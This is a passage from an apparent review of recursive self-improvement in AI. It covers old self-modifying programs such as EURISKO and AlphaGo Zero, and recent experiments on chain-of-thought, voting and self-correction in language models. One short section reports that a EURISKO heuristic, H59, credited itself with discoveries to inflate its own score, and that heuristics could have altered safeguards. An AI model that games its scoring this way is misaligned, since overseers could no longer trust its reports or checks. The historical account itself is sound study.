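The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and research inputs still grow threefold, r is about 1.6 and the required gain falls to 9–10% per point. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Dividing one growth rate by another is also a crude way to estimate r. Erdil and colleagues found that this method gave 2.4 for Stockfish,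 almost three times their more careful estimate.

AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines with accelerating curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can speed up progress without feedback from AI to research, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that r is above 1.

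Even if AI research accelerated, the gains might be confined to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at writing efficient code, where a computer can check the result, while its judgement in business or medicine improved much more slowly. That would satisfy the growth equation without producing Good's ultraintelligent machine. Some gains would also run out early. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed.

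On the other hand, the supply of computers isn't fixed. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but it would be slower because it depends on factories, power stations and permission to build. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

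Companies could greatly improve these estimates by publishing more data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first account of how the company divides its compute. METR tried to measure the effect of AI on research there in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which a later section describes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

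## Programs that changed themselves before language models

Since the 1950s, programmers have built software that changes parts of itself. Records of the best-documented programs show what each could change, what it gained and where it stopped improving.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he could. According to *Executable Archaeology* (2026), a study of another early AI program, Samuel's was the first system to learn by playing against itself and may have been the first program to use machine learning.

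Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of terms, each of which measured a feature of the board, such as the number of squares a player could move to. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a version that could change the weights and choose which 16 terms to use from the 38 that Samuel had supplied.

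Samuel needed a way to tell whether a new formula was better, but the formula was the program's only measure of a good position. So he had the program compare a position's score with the score it calculated a move later by looking ahead. The later score used the same formula but took in more of the game, so it was usually more reliable. The program then adjusted the formula's coefficients to bring the first score closer to the second.

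A useless formula could have passed this test. If it only counted the squares on the board, for example, the two scores would always match. Samuel therefore added a term for the advantage in pieces, which the program could not alter. He noted that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would get better at giving its pieces away.

After 28 games of self-play, Samuel's checkers program was a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. Samuel made the learning steadier by changing the procedure himself. For example, he had the program bring a new term into its scoring formula every 32 moves instead of every eight.

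In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported that this kind of learning soon reached a plateau because the list of terms was inadequate. He had made no progress in getting the program to invent its own terms. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, though it drew a hurried game with him in person.

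### AM and its successor

Douglas Lenat finished AM, the Automated Mathematician, at Stanford in 1976. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour.

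AM could add concepts but could not change its heuristics. After about 200 discoveries, it began to propose concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat wrote new heuristics, which raised the share slightly.

His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so heuristics could modify one another. In an example from *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), one heuristic recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied this to a rule called H12 by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The new rule passed that test much more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote and tested several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept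 was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, which was a change to what the opening section calls the improver.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game and a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO then varied the fleet, simulated battles and drew design rules from the winners. This took 1,300 hours of computing and, according to Johnson, some 10,000 battles.

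The fleet EURISKO produced for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, EURISKO still had 46 ships when its opponent had one left. It won the tournament that year and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules, and they then asked Lenat not to come back.

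Some of the designs exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat had a large part in these results. Each morning he reviewed EURISKO's overnight work, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks even 40% is probably too high, because Lenat was promoting his software. The 1982 win is the better evidence for EURISKO, because the new rules had made many of its best designs illegal or useless, but its general heuristics still worked, including one that favoured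 nearly extreme designs.

### The rule that took credit

EURISKO gave each heuristic a score for its worth, up to about 1,000. One new heuristic, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. Another new heuristic was a rule to delete every heuristic a machine had written, and it was one of the first to be deleted.

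Lenat had also let EURISKO edit the code that controlled what it did next, but these edits always caused bugs. In mathematics, EURISKO ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

The heuristics did better in a simulation of biological evolution. The simulated animals hardly improved when EURISKO mutated them at random, but improved quickly when its heuristics guided the mutations. One of these heuristics was to change two traits together if they had changed together in earlier successes. This comparison shows that the heuristics helped, but not that EURISKO got better at finding new ones.

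### Why AM appeared to work

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown asked why AM had succeeded and why discovering new heuristics was so much harder. They emphasised how the programs represented their concepts. Lenat explains the problem in more detail in his paper on EURISKO.

AM defined each concept with a short Lisp program, and found new concepts by making small changes to these programs. The definition of a set of sets, for example, checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a list of lists, which is also meaningful. Because Lisp is so closely related to mathematics, small changes to short definitions often produced meaningful concepts. But AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to the longer ones were much less likely to be useful.

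Heuristics were harder still. Some had conditions or actions more than a page long, and changing them almost always made them useless or worse. Lenat had more success after he split heuristics into many small parts with specific purposes, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. EURISKO could then suggest new kinds of parts itself.

This explanation is convincing because it accounts for both AM's success and its decline, and because the remedy worked to some extent. It also means that AM owed much of its apparent talent to Lenat's choice of language. But Lenat changed many things over six years, so it's hard to know how much this change mattered. In an online post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had followed up with studies of why it succeeded and failed.

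Such studies are now easier because EURISKO's code is available. Lenat had shared little of it, but in November 2023, after his death, a programmer found it in a Stanford archive, as White_Flame (2023) recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*. Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version that runs on current computers. Researchers could run this version with and without its ability to revise heuristics and compare the results.

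### Evolving the program that does the evolving

Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed a more general approach in his 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. In ordinary genetic programming, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs, keeps those that score best and repeats the process, but the method of making changes stays the same. Schmidhuber proposed evolving that method too, using programs that modify other programs and score well if the programs they produce score well. Further programs could evolve the modifiers, and so on.

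In a set of slides, Schmidhuber (2017) called his own design the first concrete one for recursively self-improving AI. That is debatable, since EURISKO's heuristics were already modifying one another by 1983, although Schmidhuber's design has a clearer series of levels.

Each level of modification makes testing take longer. Suppose an ordinary program takes one second to test, and judging a program that modifies others requires testing 100 of its products. Testing a modifier then takes 100 seconds, testing a program that modifies modifiers takes nearly three hours, and testing one level higher takes almost 12 days. Lenat had met a milder form of this problem, since testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept.

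From 1994, Schmidhuber worked on learners that didn't need separate levels. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, he described a system that could develop its own search strategies instead of relying on fixed random mutation. Some of its instructions could edit the system's instructions, including themselves.

From time to time, such a learner calculates its average reward per step since each change to its instructions. It keeps a change only if that average is higher than the average since the previous surviving change or, for the first change, since the learner started. Otherwise it restores the old instructions.

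For example, suppose a learner earns 100 units of reward in its first 1,000 steps and then makes a change. It earns 60 units in the next 400 steps, makes another change, and earns 10 in the 100 steps after that. It has averaged 0.11 units per step over its whole life, 0.14 since the first change and 0.10 since the second. It therefore keeps the first change and undoes the second.

Steps spent on editing count too, so a learner that wastes time modifying itself lowers its own average. Unlike a Gödel machine, it doesn't need to prove that a change is useful. But it may keep a bad change because of luck or because its environment became easier, at least until a later check. The early experiments used small problems such as simulated mazes, so they provide little evidence of how far this kind of improvement could go.

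### Automated design with a fixed search

Researchers have automated parts of neural network design since around 1990. In neural architecture search, a program proposes network layouts, trains a network with each one and uses the results to choose what to try next. People usually supply the building blocks. Real, Liang and colleagues point out in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) that these blocks often include so many good designs that advanced search methods do only slightly better than random choice. In such cases, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the blocks.

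Real and colleagues gave their search far less help. It built learning algorithms from 65 basic operations, mostly school mathematics such as multiplication and sine. Each algorithm had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. All three were empty when the search began. In each cycle, the search picked about ten algorithms at random from its population, copied the best of them, usually with a random change, and discarded the oldest algorithm in the population.

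Even for a trivial task, good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹². A processor core testing 10,000 algorithms a second would take about three years to test that many. The evolutionary search still rediscovered small neural networks and a standard way to train them. It then found algorithms that did better than those networks on simple image-recognition tasks. These algorithms used techniques that human researchers also use.

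Real and colleagues cite Lenat and Schmidhuber as pioneers of programs that improve themselves, but chose not to require self-improvement in AutoML-Zero. Its search produced better learning algorithms but never used them to improve the search itself. Those algorithms couldn't simply have replaced the search method, because an algorithm that classifies images can't choose useful changes to a program. AlphaEvolve, covered in a later section, uses language models to propose the changes.

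### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without training on human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a Go position as input, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses both to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Training brings the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. The improved network then guides the next search.

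Like AlphaGo Zero, Samuel's program learned from its own look-ahead, but it had to choose features of a position from his list, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network could learn which features mattered. The rules of Go also gave AlphaGo Zero a reliable evaluator.

A better network produced better training games, so the program improved part of the process that trained it, but the search and training methods remained as DeepMind wrote them. Progress was very fast at first and then slowed. DeepMind made a stronger version by doubling the network's depth and training it for 40 days.

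### Did they all stall?

The table applies the four questions from the opening section to these programs.

| Program | Does the gain persist? | Does it reach the improver? | Do gains hold up or grow? | Source of the evaluator's information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Yes | In part, through better look-ahead | No, it reached a plateau | Rules of checkers and a fixed term for pieces |
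| AM | Yes | No, its heuristics were fixed | No, the share of good concepts fell | Lenat's heuristics |
| EURISKO | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Simulations and Lenat's judgement |
| Schmidhuber's 1987 design | Yes | Yes | Little evidence | Scores on tasks |
| Later self-modifying learners | Yes, while rewards justify it | Yes | Little evidence beyond small problems | Rewards from the environment |
| Architecture search and AutoML-Zero | Yes | No, the search is fixed | Not tested from one search to the next | Accuracy on test data |
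| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | In part, through better training games | They slowed after a fast start | Rules of Go |

None of these programs showed gains that kept growing, but that is weak evidence that self-improving programs generally stall. Even if eight such programs picked at random had all stalled, the true share that stall could plausibly be as low as 69%. These programs are also not a random sample, because they are famous or well documented, and many failures were probably never published. Projects also end for reasons other than stalling. Lenat, for example, came to think that learning programs needed a large base of everyday knowledge, so he went on to build one, called Cyc.

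In the clearest stalls, those of Samuel's program and AM, the program ran into the limits of something its programmers had supplied. For Samuel's program this was the list of terms, and for AM it was the heuristics and Lisp definitions. Such limits need not be permanent. Fifty years after Samuel reported his plateau, AlphaGo Zero learned from its own look-ahead without a list of terms and far surpassed the best human players. But people had removed that limit by replacing the list with a neural network.

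## Experiments on chain-of-thought, self-critique and reflection

AlphaGo Zero improved because training changed its network, but a language model can give better answers while its weights stay fixed, by writing out its reasoning, making several attempts, or criticising and revising its own work. Experiments since 2022 show that written reasoning and repeated attempts usually help. Self-criticism can improve style, but it does little to improve reasoning unless something outside the model shows where the mistakes are.

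### Written steps

Chain-of-thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce it by putting a few solved problems, usually eight, in the prompt with their working. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problem in the prompt gave only a final answer, but when that problem also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

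The steps help because a language model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers for each fragment of text it produces. A model that answers immediately has to fit all the arithmetic into very few passes. If it first writes down the 3, the next pass can start from that result and only has to add 6. Written steps therefore let the model do more calculations in sequence, each building on the one before.

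Wei and colleagues tested whether extra text alone would have the same effect as chain-of-thought. They had models write a row of dots before answering, which allows more passes through the network but leaves no written results to build on. Accuracy was about the same as without chain-of-thought, both in this test and when the models gave their reasoning after the answer. These results suggest that models using chain-of-thought rely on the steps they have written down.

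On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, chain-of-thought more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. It helped only models with around 100 billion weights or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. It also did little for problems that needed just one step. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which the section on training covers.

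### Voting on several attempts

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In self-consistency, the model works through the question several times from the beginning, and a program returns the most common final answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems with one attempt, 82.5% with a vote of three and 88.2% with a vote of nine.

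Voting over many attempts picks out the answer a model already tends to give. If the model solves a problem in half of its attempts and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, the right answer will nearly always win a large vote. But if it makes the same mistake in 60% of its attempts, more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can match, so it works better for numbers than for essays.

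### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give specific feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The model receives its earlier drafts and feedback each time. The feedback and revision steps repeat for a set number of rounds, at most four in their experiments, or until the feedback calls for no more changes.

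Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion the same year, for tasks that an agent can attempt more than once. After a failure, the model writes a reflection, a short comment on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes it in the prompt for the next attempt. The experiments used different methods to detect failure. In simulated household tasks, the agent got this feedback from the environment. In programming, the computer ran tests that the model had written. Huang and colleagues report that the experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, used the correct answers.

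Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length.

1. The first program sorts the list and returns the value at position n/2, rounded down, where n is the length and positions count from 0. For the list 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3.
2. A test reports that the answer should have been 2.5.
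3. The model writes a reflection: "I forgot lists of even length. Average the two middle values."
4. The next program averages positions n/2 and n/2 + 1, returns 3.5 and fails the same test.
5. The model adds that positions start at 0, so the middle positions in a list of four are 1 and 2.
6. The third program returns 2.5 and passes.

Without the test, the model would have had to find the problem with even lists by rereading its code, and it might have missed it. With the test but no reflections, it could have discarded the failed program and started again, which might have worked just as well. Most of the experiments below compare these possibilities.

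### Large gains in style, small gains in maths

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks and compared the results with the same model's first drafts. These are GPT-4's scores, in percent.

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
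| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a sentence | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving maths problems | Correct answers | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The maths score hardly changed. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 also stayed at its starting score of 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to poor feedback, since ChatGPT said that everything looked good on 94% of the maths problems. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

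This plausibly explains the whole pattern, because a dull reply or a missing concept is visible on the page, while a wrong line of algebra can look correct. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly argues that self-correction depends on the task, and may work where a model can check its answer against explicit constraints. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, cite a study of literary translation with nine models, in which refinement mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved faithfulness to the original less reliably.

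Some of the gains may also have come from poor first prompts. On the task with the given concepts, Madaan and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

### Self-correction without the answers

Huang and colleagues noticed that several successful experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the loop ended before the model could change it to a wrong one. They compared this procedure with intrinsic self-correction, in which the model receives no outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

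| Model and test | First answer | Round 1, no labels | Round 2, no labels | Stopped by answer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised accuracy on every test when they used the correct-answer labels, but without them every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. The smaller differences for GPT-4 are uncertain because it was tested on only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA.

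The labels can produce large gains without any skill at self-correction. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so someone who knew an answer was wrong could guess among the other four, and then among the remaining three if that guess was also wrong. This would fix half of the wrong answers on average and raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with labels.

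The collapse to 38.1% on the same test probably reflects the prompt more than the model's judgement. The wrong options often sound relevant, and a request to look for problems can push a model towards one of them. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reported that self-correction works if the prompt is neutral and the model always picks the most likely next token. It covered four models and gave no error bars. But Huang and colleagues had used these settings with two other models, and accuracy still fell. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%.

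### A model of fixing and spoiling

A loop can be better at fixing wrong answers than it is bad at spoiling right ones, and still lower the score. To see why, let A be the share of answers that are right. In each round, the loop fixes a wrong answer with probability p and spoils a right one with probability q. The new accuracy is

A′ = (1 − q)A + p(1 − A)

Accuracy stops changing when the loop spoils as many answers as it fixes. This happens when A equals

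p/(p + q)

The starting accuracy doesn't affect this limit. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − p − q, so accuracy changes less each round if p + q is less than 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula and found that it closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds.

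Two hypothetical loops both start at 70%. In one, the model only rereads its answers, with p = 0.10 and q = 0.05. In the other, it also has a test suite, with p = 0.30 and q = 0.01.

| Round | Rereading only | With a test suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 68.7% | 88.0% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 92.6% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 96.1% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 96.8% |

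The model that only rereads its answers fixes 10% of the wrong ones (p) and spoils 5% of the right ones (q). If 70 of 100 answers start out right, it fixes 3 and spoils 3.5 on average, so its accuracy falls slightly. With the same p and q, a weaker model that started at 50% would improve. For a given p, the more accurate a model already is, the smaller q has to be for revision to help. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, answer labels set q to zero, so revision could not lower accuracy.

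The rates p and q don't improve from round to round in either loop. With the test suite, accuracy rises by 8.3 points, then 5.7, then 4.0, because fewer wrong answers remain and the loop gets no better at fixing them. For the gains to grow, a successful round would have to raise p or lower q in later rounds. The next section considers whether a loop that does neither can still count as recursive.

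### Retests on newer models

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for 29 open-weight models, some of them trained to reason, on reading comprehension, maths and causal inference. One round of intrinsic self-correction lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common in reading comprehension, where 20 of 28 models got worse. Llama-3.1-70B, one of those 20, fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. It still lost about one point, because it started at 89% and revision at those rates lowers any accuracy above about 87%.

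In maths, 18 of the 28 models did not get worse, which is more encouraging than Huang and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, gained 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, going from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is surprisingly low for this model on school maths, so its first answers may have had problems other than bad reasoning.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) investigated how grading errors can distort measurements of self-correction. A grading program marks even a correct answer wrong if it can't find it in the model's text, for example because the model ran out of space before finishing. If the revision states the same answer clearly, the program records a correction even though the reasoning hasn't changed. The opposite error can occur when a readable answer is followed by an unreadable one.

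Chen, Qu and Wang separated these cases from changes between two readable answers. Where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, readability generally had a larger effect than changed answers. They also made models finish their existing reasoning with a readable answer, which removed much of the apparent effect of revision. In a small check on two much larger models, changed answers had no net effect in any of the five tests, although the total gain reached 27.5 points in one. This is good evidence that some reported self-correction is really better formatting. The evidence is weaker for reasoning models, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models they studied most.

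*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest retest of commercial reasoning models. It has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and maths. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. Models could revise their responses over five turns.

| Model | First response passes | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told what was missing |
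|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The models could make the changes once they were told what to change. Even without advice on how to meet it, the checklist raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75.8%. Lee and colleagues concluded that models struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably right, but the checklist also gives a model the examiners' criteria, which it may be unable to infer from its own response.

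The results varied by subject. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law, and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected its answers on a set of competition maths problems. After its first turn, DeepSeek-R1 did much less checking and used about 70% less reasoning text. Its rates of fixing and spoiling answers also varied widely. In the first revision, 2.6% of all its answers went from right to wrong, compared with 19.1% in the second. The formula with fixed p and q is therefore only a rough guide for such a model.

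More rounds of correction often add little. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds with two Qwen3 models, and most of the improvement came in the first. When the procedure kept only revisions that scored better on an internal measure, the later rounds brought no further gain.

A reasoning model may correct itself before giving its first answer, so a small gain from a second look doesn't show that it can't self-correct. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models can recover from mistakes that researchers insert into their chain-of-thought, even without special training in reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) suggests that this kind of built-in correction is why additional correction methods brought DeepSeek-V3 only marginal gains. Training can also make revision more effective. In *ThinkTwice*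 (2026), a small model trained both to solve problems and to refine its solutions scored 4.5 points higher after refinement than one trained with a standard method.

Huang and colleagues' negative result therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Some newer models correct some of their mistakes without help, but the gains are unreliable, and on difficult problems they are usually small compared with the gains from outside feedback. The tests of leading commercial models date from 2025, and more recent models may do better.

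### Is it the feedback or the extra attempt?

Even when a revised answer is better, the criticism may not be the cause. A model that drafts an answer, then criticises and revises it three times, makes seven calls, and a vote among seven separate attempts might have done better. Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%.

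In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods with voting on two maths tests, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. In each comparison, voting could use as much generated text as the other method had used. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting did better in all 18 comparisons in which the model inspected its own work, although only two of the differences remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. With the smallest model, Reflexion never made a second attempt, because the model judged all its answers correct.

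Mirzaei also isolated the effect of self-evaluation. Each model produced eight answers, and either the model or a vote selected the best one. For the smallest model, voting beat the model's own choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tests. For the largest, it did so by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Results from small models may therefore overstate how badly larger ones judge their own work.

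*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 configurations of four methods on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. On 1,000 questions from a broad knowledge and reasoning test, chain-of-thought alone scored 64.3%. The best configuration scored 71.4% but used about 20 times as much computing power as chain-of-thought alone. Voting among ten answers scored 68.7%, and self-refinement consistently scored below plain chain-of-thought.

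The best configuration was a mixture of agents. Several copies of the model answer the question, further copies read all the answers and write new ones, and a last copy combines the results. This beat voting by 2.7 points, so having a model compare several answers may work better than taking a vote. The difference is small enough for a test of this size that some of it could be chance.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) argues for refinement, using a method in which a model repeatedly continues, criticises and corrects each of several attempts. This takes more computation than making the same number of attempts without refining them, so the method would also have to beat a vote among a larger number of unrefined attempts to show that the criticism was worth the extra computation.

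### Placebos for programmers

Feedback should help more with code, because a failed test contains new information. Verma (2026) tested this in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Small models attempted 378 programming tasks and could retry each failed one up to eight times. Some retries started afresh, while others included the failed program and, as a placebo, a bare notice that it was wrong. Others included the real test output, with or without an instruction to reflect on the failure first. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

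| What the model received for a retry | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt. Retrying with the test output raised this by 12.2 points, but starting afresh raised it by 18.3 points. A study without the other conditions would have credited the 12.2-point gain to the test output. The models tended to repeat their failed programs. When they could see the last attempt, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Reflection reduced this repetition but used far more text.

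The tests were still valuable as an evaluator. In every condition, they determined when a program was good enough to keep, so the model never went on to spoil a correct one. Their detailed output, however, made no measurable difference. That may not hold for larger models. The harm from seeing a failed program shrank as the models' first attempts got better, and starting afresh takes much more work in a large software project than in a short exercise.

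İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that the content of test results helped, again with very small models. The study used 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. New attempts from scratch solved 26, while attempts in which the model was shown its failed code solved 8. Adding facts from the test run raised the 8 to 26, and adding generic advice instead raised it to 11. The facts seem to have undone the harm from showing the failed code, but they didn't make repair better than a fresh start. This is tentative, because generic advice did better than real facts in a small separate sample.

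### A better critic

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated the model that solves a problem (the student) from the model that criticises the solution (the teacher). They used 13 open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion weights, in both roles. The tasks were olympiad maths, competitive programming, language puzzles and visual puzzles. A student had up to ten attempts and stopped when a checker accepted its answer. Between attempts, it received no comments, its own comments, or comments from another model.

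| Task | Retry without comments | Own comments | Best available teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad maths | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Visual puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

A model's own comments helped somewhat on three of the four tasks, so self-criticism can be useful once a checker has established that an answer is wrong. The best teacher helped much more, even though it had no access to the solution. The comparison slightly overstates the teachers' advantage, because the researchers picked the best one for each student after seeing the results.

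However, gains varied more between students than between teachers, and some models that did well on their initial attempt made poor use of advice. The first attempt after feedback produced 31% to 58% of the total gain over ten attempts, and later attempts added progressively less.

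## Whether refinement by prompting is a weak form of recursive self-improvement

When a model drafts, criticises and revises an answer, it helps improve its own output. Some researchers call this a weak form of recursive self-improvement, while others don't consider it recursive at all. Ordinary refinement isn't recursive, because nothing in the loop gets better at making improvements. But a few prompting methods also revise the instructions they use to make improvements, and there is now fairly good evidence that one method's revised instructions work better.

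### Two meanings of "weak"

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, divided self-changing software into three levels. Software at the first level modifies itself without getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. Software at the second level improves itself, which he called "weak self-improvement". Software at the third level improves itself recursively, which he called "strong". So "weak" originally meant that the improvement was not recursive. Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the third level.

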